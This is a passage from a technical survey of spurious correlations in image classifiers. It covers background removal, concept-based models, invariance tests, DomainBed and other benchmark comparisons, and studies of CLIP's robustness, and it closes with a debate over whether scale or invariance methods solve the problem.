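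Cut-outs also help measure how much a background matters. The CounterAnimals dataset contains photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the uncommon ones. Removing the backgrounds only reduced the difference to 8.5 points, even when the true label was used to choose the cut-out. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs in uncommon surroundings are probably harder for other reasons too, so a drop in accuracy in unusual places isn't all due to the background.

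Sometimes the background is needed. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, cite an experiment on part of ImageNet in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong. They therefore classify both a crop of the object and the whole image. Each prediction's confidence is multiplied by a score for how clearly the region shows an object, and the higher product wins. (The whole image gets the score of the clearest object in it.)

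The rule compares CLIP's predictions for the crop and the whole image and keeps whichever has the higher confidence. In one example, CLIP labels a cropped car a plug with 46% confidence but labels the whole image a car with 80%, so the rule chooses "car". In another, it labels the crop an apple with 99% confidence and the whole image a tennis ball with 89%, so the rule chooses "apple". The rule depends on the classifier being less confident when it is wrong. If grass makes the classifier 95% sure that a camel is a cow, and it is only 90% sure that the crop shows a camel, the rule chooses "cow".

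Cutting out the object removes any background cue, so a researcher needs to know only that the cue lies outside the object, not what it is. Cues on the object remain, such as the sex of a person whose hair colour is the label, or a drainage tube that crosses the lung on an X-ray. Differences in image quality between cameras also remain. If the segmentation network misses the animal or includes the grass around its legs, the classifier receives a faulty cut-out.

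### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model describes the image before it classifies it. One part of the network turns the image into a list of numbers, a, that show how strongly each named concept, such as "red" or "round", is present. A linear layer with weights W then calculates the class scores, W·a. A person can read the weights and set the one for "grass" to zero. In older versions, people had to label the concepts in the training images. Many newer ones use CLIP to measure how well each image matches each concept's name.

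Naming the concepts a model uses doesn't make them stable. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, note that concept-based models usually assume that training and test data have the same distribution, and do worse when it changes. For example, a model trained on photographs may recognize apples partly by the concept "red", which doesn't help with a pencil sketch.

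Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, try to find such concepts without any sketches. A language model lists other kinds of images, such as clip art and 3D renderings. The method then subtracts CLIP's representation of the words "a photo of an apple" from its representation of "a sketch of an apple", and compares the difference with each concept to estimate how that concept would change in a sketch. It penalizes the size of W times these changes, so that the classifier relies less on concepts that would shift its scores.

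With concepts written by people, the penalty raised accuracy on paintings of birds from 50.5% to 55.5% and on sculptures of animals from 70.4% to 75.8%, with almost no change on photographs. But CLIP without training on these datasets got 82.1% on the sculptures. It also beat the concept model with the penalty on clip art and 3D renderings, though not on the paintings. Where CLIP did better, the extra training on photographs had reduced robustness by more than the penalty restored.

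The language model has to generate the right kind of change, but it doesn't have to name the affected concepts. If a cue isn't on the concept list, no one can remove it by name, and it can still influence the classifier through the other concepts. For example, a network may score an animal as more "cow-shaped" when it stands on grass.

### Asking for a list of likely cues

Language models can also suggest the cues themselves. In *PRISM* (2025), a language model takes the class names and writes scene descriptions that pair them with different possible cues. The method uses these descriptions to learn a linear projection that reduces the cues' influence on a vision-language model's features. It needs no images to find the cues, but a list based on class names can only contain widely known associations. The list might include grass for cows, but not the marks that one hospital's scanner leaves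 on its images.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for image search, not classification. A captioning model describes each image, a language model extracts the things mentioned, and a program checks which of them are more common among the top search results than in the whole collection. When searching a collection of faces for "good", one model returned a disproportionate number of smiling faces.

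The captions don't have to be accurate. Suppose the captioner mentions 70% of real smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10% of other faces. If 40% of all faces and 60% of the top results are smiling, the captions mention smiles for 34% and 46% of them. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 12 but keeps its direction. Parent and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the captioner is more likely to mention a feature when it is present than when it is absent. The proof assumes the same error rates in both sets of images, which may fail if the captioner is biased toward reporting smiles on certain kinds of faces.

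Of the 15 significant associations that could be checked on a second collection of faces, 14 had the same direction there. An association alone is not evidence of a mistake, though. A search for cows should return more pictures with horns, for example, so a person still has to decide which associations are spurious.

### Testing named features for invariance

Comparing environments could help with that decision. Once features have names, a researcher can put them in a table and look for the ones whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, as ICP does.

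Invariance-based selection can work well when the features are measured directly. In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) used readings from the light tunnel in which Gamella and colleagues tested methods for recovering variables from pictures. They tried to find which of 11 recorded quantities directly cause a light sensor's reading. With 1,000 samples from each of two environments, a nonlinear version of ICP selected nothing, while their new method recovered the five true causes, which were the brightness of the three colours and the angles of the two filters.

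The method trains a predictor together with a gate for each feature, which controls whether the predictor can use it. In each environment, an opposing network is trained to predict the predictor's remaining errors from the features it used. If those errors are predictable, the relation between the features and the label differs from what the predictor assumes, and training penalizes the predictor. Adjusting the gates gradually replaces the search through every subset of features, but it can't be expected to find the right answer in every case because the general problem is so hard.

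Visual concepts are less reliable than sensor readings because a network has to estimate them. Suppose an animal's shape determines its label perfectly, but the network judges shape correctly 95% of the time on the animal's usual background and 80% of the time on an unusual one. If 80% of the animals in one country and 90% in another stand on their usual background, the estimated shape is right 92% of the time in the first country and 93.5% in the second. With enough photographs, ICP would reject shape because of these estimation errors.

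In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) came closest to an invariance test on named visual concepts. They generated 200 images for each of 224 concepts and used them to find the direction in a classifier's features that corresponds to each concept. They then clustered the training photographs by similarity and treated the clusters as environments.

The method calculates how strongly further training on each environment would push the classifier to associate a concept with a class. The variance of this number across environments is the concept's sensitivity. If the numbers for "bed" and "cat" are 3, 0 and 3 in three environments, the variance is 2, while a concept that scores 2 in every environment has a variance of zero. The method treats sensitive concepts as spurious and blends images of them into photographs of the other classes, so that dogs appear with beds too.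 It repeats both steps throughout training.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | Best other method | *Discover and Cure* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift), worst-group accuracy | 62.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| Satellite images, worst-group accuracy | 32.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |
| Skin lesions, AUC | 0.364 | 0.455 | 0.551 |

The method brought a substantial gain on MetaShift. On skin lesions, it clearly beat the other methods but scored only a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On Waterbirds, the researchers also gave extra weight to the rare groups, so that result depended on group labels.

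The exact cue doesn't have to be on the list if something similar is. When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the list for Waterbirds, the method picked "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. For skin lesion images, where rulers were a cue, it picked "stripes". The method would miss a cue that resembles nothing on the list. It would also miss a cue that accompanies its class in every photograph, because the cue's role then never varies. The score can also wrongly mark a core feature as spurious, for example if a coat pattern is common in some clusters of cat pictures and rare in others.

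Gu and colleagues also tried their method on images, using 500 unnamed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained linear classifiers on these features to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the first environment, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 90% of landbirds were on land. In the second, the figures were 75% and 70%, and in the test data both were 2%. Their method did about as well as a classifier trained on birds with random backgrounds. IRM and group DRO did worse than an ordinary linear classifier trained only on the second environment.

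The result is encouraging because nobody had to name the background, and two environments were enough even though pretrained features partly mix bird and background. But each environment had 50,000 images, far more than the original Waterbirds, and the two differed only in one planted cue. The 500 features also have no names, so a person can't easily check whether the ones that passed describe the bird.

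## Do these methods beat ordinary training, and does large-scale pretraining help?

Most of the methods described so far beat ordinary training (ERM) in the papers that introduced them. Those results are hard to compare because each team chose its own network, datasets and tuning. When researchers ran many methods under one protocol, the advantage over ERM often disappeared.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a program for testing methods that train on several environments and then predict in a new one. The first version covered nine methods and seven datasets. Two of the datasets contain handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. The other five are PACS (pictures in four styles), VLCS (photographs from four older collections), Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (wildlife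 camera images from different locations) and DomainNet (images in six styles).

They left out each environment in turn, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. For each test, they tried 20 random settings of each method. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven datasets, with one column for each way of choosing among the 20 settings.

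| Method | Chosen on held-out training images | Chosen on a left-out training environment | Chosen on test-environment images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, with environments as groups | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Four methods that match feature distributions | 66.1 to 67.2 | 61.1 to 64.7 | 68.2 to 69.4 |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
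| MLDG, which simulates a shift during training | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the datasets, scoring 85.7% on PACS, for example, compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM did so well because they used a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and recolouring of the training images). They think of augmentation as a way to remove features. Changing the colours of many training images makes colour less useful for predicting the label.

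IRM and group DRO fell behind mainly on DomainNet, where they scored 35.7% and 33.7%, compared with 41.2% for ERM. Group DRO's results here are compatible with its success in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, because it had less information in DomainBed. The group labels in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments identified the cue itself, such as the background behind each bird, but DomainBed's identify only the environment.

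Later studies found much the same. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) gives averages for the five non-digit DomainBed datasets: 63.3% for ERM, 61.6% for IRM, 60.9% for group DRO, 63.4% for Mixup and 63.6% for MLDG. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), researchers added spurious correlations to medical data. The methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained on data without the added correlation.

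*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that some established methods did worse than ERM on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, even though they also received a few unlabelled images from the new environment. Many of these methods try to make the overall distribution of features the same in the old and new environments. Suppose 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand in the training data, and the new environment reverses this. If both animals are equally common, half the pictures show grass in each environment. The background's distribution already matches, so matching the distributions does not require discarding it.

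The paper's own method, which does not match distributions, improved accuracy over ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. However, ERM had no images from the new environment to learn from.

### Choosing the settings

In the DomainBed table, how researchers choose the settings can affect scores more than which method they use. The effect is clearest on Colored MNIST. ERM and IRM both scored about 52% when researchers chose the settings using held-out training images. When they used images from the test environment instead, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%.

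The figure of 52% is an average over three test environments, and ERM does well in two of them and badly in the third. Colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments. When the test environment is one of the first two, the training data include the third, so colour matches the label only about half the time in training. ERM then has to use shape, which is right 75% of the time. When the third environment is the test, colour matches 85% of the training labels, and a classifier that uses colour gets 10% right in the test. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%.

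Accuracy on held-out training images can't reveal this failure. A network that uses colour gets 85% of them right and one that uses shape gets 75%, so a researcher who goes by this score will reject the better network. Holding out one of the two training environments doesn't help either, because a network that uses colour still gets 80% or 90% of that environment's images right.

Choosing models on test images avoids the mistake but requires labelled images from an environment that is supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, and they allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test data. IRM's small lead under this rule depends entirely on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

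"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" concludes that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Methods that infer groups also depend on how their settings are chosen. Just Train Twice, for example, did much worse when it was tuned without group labels.

Pretraining can also leak information about the test environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task ignores pretrained weights. DomainBed's networks for natural images start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. On PACS, ERM got 97.8% right when photographs were the held-out style, compared with 78.0% for cartoons and 79.1% for sketches. Photographs may be easier to classify, but the gap may also reflect the network's exposure to photographs during pretraining.

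### Benchmarks that disagree

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared the published worst-group accuracies of 22 methods on several benchmarks. Methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do badly on NICO++, a dataset of images showing objects in varied contexts. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains the last layer, was the second worst on NICO++.

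They propose that a good benchmark should meet three conditions:

1. ERM does much worse on some groups than on others.
2. Different methods get different scores.
3. The benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task:

K = log [ P(labels of the worst group | images, reweighted network) / P(labels of the worst group | images, ERM network) ].

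The reweighted network is trained with more weight on images from rare groups. Suppose the worst group is a single photograph of a cow on sand. If the ERM network gives "cow" a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted network gives it 0.6, then K is ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3, or about 1.1. If K is near zero, reweighting hardly helps, so the difficulty comes from something else.

ImageNet-9, the test of objects on new backgrounds, met none of the three conditions, because scores differed little between groups or between methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for seven of the other image benchmarks. Resampling means showing the network images from rare groups more often.

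| Benchmark | K | Best method | Its accuracy | Group DRO | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | Last-layer retraining | 87.8 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 1.35 | Class-balanced loss | 75.1 | 71.8 | 74.2 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | LISA, which blends selected images | 87.0 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Citybirds, with urban and rural backgrounds | 1.32 | Reweighting | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
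| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | LISA | 71.1 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | 0.18 | Resampling | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.0 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | Focal loss, which stresses hard images | 37.8 | 33.3 | 35.6 |

Six methods each come first on at least one benchmark, and last-layer retraining, which was the best on Waterbirds in the earlier published results, no longer is. But resampling is within 2.5 points of the winner on every benchmark in the table. Bell and colleagues also found that resampling, reweighting, group DRO and retraining the classifier on balanced data combined high scores with little variation between benchmarks. Choosing the wrong method from this list therefore lowers the score only slightly. However, the list favours methods that use group labels, and the researchers chose all the settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data.

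For a new dataset, they recommend calculating K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This matched or beat the other two strategies they tried on five of eight datasets. The gain was under one point on Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world. On MetaShift, the recommended method scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for resampling.

Most of these benchmarks also contain only one known shortcut. Li et al. (2023) object in *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* that Waterbirds tests only whether a method removes the background shortcut, while real data may contain several at once.

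### When better ordinary accuracy means better shifted accuracy

On many test sets, the classifier that is most accurate on data like its training data is also the most accurate in a new environment. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the classifiers fall close to a straight line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. The pattern seems to imply that spurious correlations rarely matter, since exploiting them should make a classifier more accurate on data like its training data but less accurate in the new environment.

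Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion about the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a change of environment reveals reliance on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed accuracy on the line. Those datasets don't test whether a classifier has avoided a harmful cue, though they may test whether it copes with new cameras or styles.

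*Spawrious* (2023) had made a similar point about DomainBed, where only Colored MNIST has an explicit spurious correlation. Colored MNIST is also the only DomainBed dataset where IRM clearly beat ERM, given the right settings. ERM's strong average in DomainBed is therefore weak evidence about spurious correlations, though it is better evidence that we shouldn't expect IRM to help with an arbitrary change of environment.

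An unexpected event can provide a better test. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without a researcher introducing the change. They also warn against averaging over datasets, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

Averages can hide the problem within a single test set too. Suppose a new hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, and a cue from the old hospital misleads classifiers on 300 of them:

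| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the old hospital | 85% | 95% |
| Correct among the 700 ordinary images | 490 | 630 |
| Correct among the 300 misleading images | 180 | 120 |
| Accuracy at the new hospital | 67% | 75% |

B is better at both hospitals, so these two classifiers fit the pattern. Yet B gets only 40% of the misleading images right, compared with 60% for A.

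In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect to find such images. They trained thousands of classifiers and searched the new environment's data for subsets on which classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. For example, chest X-ray classifiers with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. In some widely used benchmarks, the subset contained more than half of the test images.

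A search designed to find reversals will tend to find some, so this result is convincing because of the size and content of the subsets. The researchers also set aside images that were simply hard to classify. The best classifier on average could be the worst one for up to 75% of the new data, but this ranking doesn't show how much worse it was. If a classifier ranks worst on three quarters of the patients and still has a high average, it is probably only slightly worse than the others on those patients.

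The conflicting results may also reflect how much the environments differ, as Zhou and colleagues argue.

### What CLIP learned from the web

Most of the comparisons above used networks pretrained on ImageNet. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the web. It can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with the name of each class. Used this way, CLIP isn't trained on Waterbirds, so it can't learn that dataset's artificial link between birds and backgrounds, but it could have learned a similar link from its web data.

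*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CLIP recognized 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. It recognized 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. The lowest of these figures is above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got with standard ERM, but the 18-point drop for waterbirds on land shows that the background still matters. Other teams' figures for CLIP's worst group on Waterbirds, reported earlier, range from 22.4% to 83.6%. "CLIP" now covers many networks with different sizes and training data, and the wording of the class names also affects the results, so one score is weak evidence about the whole family.

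There is good evidence that this kind of pretraining reduces reliance on some cues. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP networks on pictures that contain a cue but not the object, including 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet. CLIP separated real class photographs from these distractors better than linear classifiers did, and larger versions consistently did better. But it did much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and with pictures that contained written words. A classifier that never uses text rarely makes those errors.

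CLIP can also lose some of its robustness after pretraining. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts each class's images by how strongly they show its spurious features, and compares a model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. If models that get 90% right where the cues are strong usually get 70% right where they are weak, a model that gets 90% and 75% has an effective robustness of 5 points. When the researchers froze CLIP's image network and trained a linear classifier on top of it using ImageNet, its effective robustness fell significantly. The representation had not changed, so the new classifier must have used it differently. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that much of the damage happens in the last layer.

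The 89 models in that study also tended to have trouble with the same classes. The correlation between two models' per-class gaps averaged 0.69, which suggests that much of the problem comes from what the photographs of a class have in common rather than from a particular network.

Recent methods for generalizing to new environments score much higher than earlier ones, but they also start from networks pretrained on web-scale data, which makes it harder to tell where the gains come from. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) ask whether the methods themselves are improving at all.

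### The CounterAnimal dispute

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that CLIP had looked robust partly because of how researchers chose the tests. Most test sets contained cues that fool ImageNet classifiers, so the team built CounterAnimal, the collection of animal images in usual and unusual surroundings described earlier, to capture cues that CLIP might have learned from its own data.

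CLIP networks with different designs and training data all did worse in the unusual surroundings, while the same change had little effect on ImageNet classifiers. Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's training objective adds no robustness of its own. Larger networks and better training data did help.

The comparison with ImageNet classifiers has the same weakness as the tests that Wang and colleagues criticize, except that it probably disadvantages CLIP instead of the ImageNet classifiers. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that CounterAnimal's division into easy and hard photographs depended on CLIP's accuracy. A test built around one model's mistakes will usually be hardest for that model and similar ones. CounterAnimal is therefore stronger evidence that CLIP has weaknesses than that ImageNet classifiers have fewer.

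It is also unclear how many of those mistakes come from the background. When Rubinstein and colleagues cut the animals out of their backgrounds before classifying them, two of the CLIP networks they tested kept almost their whole gap, about 10 points for one and 6 for the other.

Agarwal and colleagues examined individual errors by dividing each image into clusters of similar patches, blocking CLIP's access to one cluster at a time and measuring how much the match with the class name weakened. If the clusters that mattered most lay outside the animal, they attributed the prediction to the background. The 2021 CLIP network they examined misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they attributed only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors to the background. Background errors affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, and this 1.4-point difference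 accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in total error. CLIP more often confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

They then made a more controlled test, COVAR. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 backgrounds each, and made further edits to change the objects' size, angle and position. The table shows percentages for seven of the 18 networks they tested. The last two columns give each network's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to the background.

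| Network and training data | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Share of errors due to background | Images misclassified due to background | The same, with objects resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 29.8 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 21.6 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 | 24.8 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 23.3 |
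| ViT-bigG/14, LAION | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 21.7 |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 65.2 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 18.5 |

Among networks trained on the same data, the larger ones are more accurate, but the background misleads them about as often as it misleads the smaller ones. A larger network helps more when the edits change how large the object appears, which Agarwal and colleagues associate mainly with smaller objects. A newer network isn't always better. The background caused one version of SigLIP 2, from 2025, to misclassify about 16% of the images with new backgrounds.

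Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scaling alone cannot remove the problem and that carefully selected training data matter as much as size. The first claim fits their results for new backgrounds. The second is less secure because, when the objects changed size, a larger share of errors was attributed to the background for the smallest network trained on DataComp, one of the carefully selected datasets, than for any other network. The images are also synthetic, so some errors may come from flaws in the editing.

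### Models that answer questions about images

Newer models take an image and a question and write an answer. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two small ones, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct (2024) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (2025), on examples with many kinds of spurious correlation, then tested them on kinds absent from the fine-tuning data. As the share of spurious examples in that data rose from 0% to 100%, both models got better at the new kinds, so they had learned something more general than a list of cues. But they also got worse on ordinary images, perhaps because their shortcuts had been useful there.

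These models can also use cues from outside the image. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to give better ones. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models for images and text learned shortcuts from the text alone, which worked on data like the training data but failed elsewhere. A training method aimed at this problem raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5% across six tests where the data differed from the training data.

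Both studies show that models of that time still relied on shortcuts after training on images and text together. Those models are too old and too small for us to infer from them how often shortcuts cause mistakes in the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Will scale settle the matter?

Some researchers expect larger models and more varied data to solve the problem without any special method. A large enough training set will include cows on beaches, in snow and on city streets, so the background will predict the label less well than the animal does. The results for larger CLIP networks support this view, as does ERM's record in DomainBed. If an image fully determines its label, the right classifier has the lowest possible loss, so better training on more varied images should move a model towards it.

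Others reply that pooling more data can leave a model with the wrong relation between a feature and the label. In the earlier example, patients whose X-rays show a certain feature have a 90% chance of disease at hospital A and a 50% chance at hospital B. In the pooled data, the feature appears in 540 positive images and 140 negative ones, so ERM learns a probability of 79%, which is wrong at both hospitals. A million more X-rays in the same proportions would not change this. Krueger and colleagues make a similar point in the REx paper.

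A large network might identify the hospital from traces of the scanner and learn both probabilities. That would lower the training loss, but to predict well at hospital C, the network would also have to learn something about why the probabilities differ.

Some alignment researchers call the broader problem causal confusion, meaning that a model learns the wrong causes. They worry most about models that learn from fixed data and then choose actions. A chest tube is good evidence of a collapsed lung, for example, but removing the tube does not cure the patient. Acting on such correlations can also create situations absent from the training data. These researchers leave open whether fine-tuning can correct the mistake, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently capable model might learn the right causes because those explain the data most simply.

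The pooling argument is strongest where the image does not determine the label, as when the label is a diagnosis from a laboratory test. It is much weaker for cows and camels, because almost any clear photograph shows which animal it is. The harder problem there is training the model to rely on the animal rather than the background.

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) argues that researchers should test for invariance explicitly. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper and the DomainBed paper, concedes that the evidence that IRM outperforms ERM was limited. One explanation is that a label gives a network very little information about which features to use. Another is that IRM's training objective is hard to optimize.

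There is still a case for invariance, because several rules may fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere, and low training error can't determine which one is right. Lopez-Paz gives the example of a network that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may fail on four-digit ones, because its training data fit both the general rule for addition and a table of answers.

Lopez-Paz proposes moving the test from training to use, with language models:

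1. Ask the model which perspectives or circumstances could change the answer to a question.
2. Have it answer the question separately under each of them.
3. Ask it what all the answers have in common, and keep only that.

If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. Comparing written reasoning could be more informative than comparing labels alone. If a model explains the answer "waterbird" by mentioning only the water, the explanation shows what the model relied on, provided that it describes how the model really reached its answer.

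The paper proposes this procedure but reports no experiments with it, so it doesn't show that the procedure can compete with ERM. Lopez-Paz also points out that one model's answers are not independent. If all its training data associate an animal with the wrong habitat, its answers from every perspective may repeat the error, and finding it would require other models, outside sources or experiments.

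Lopez-Paz replies to those who rely on scale that the world keeps producing new environments, so a model always works partly outside its training data. This is a good reason to keep testing models after release, but it doesn't show that an invariance penalty would improve them. The strongest evidence for that would be a large model trained with such a penalty that beats an equally large and equally well-tuned ERM model in environments that neither model's developers had seen.
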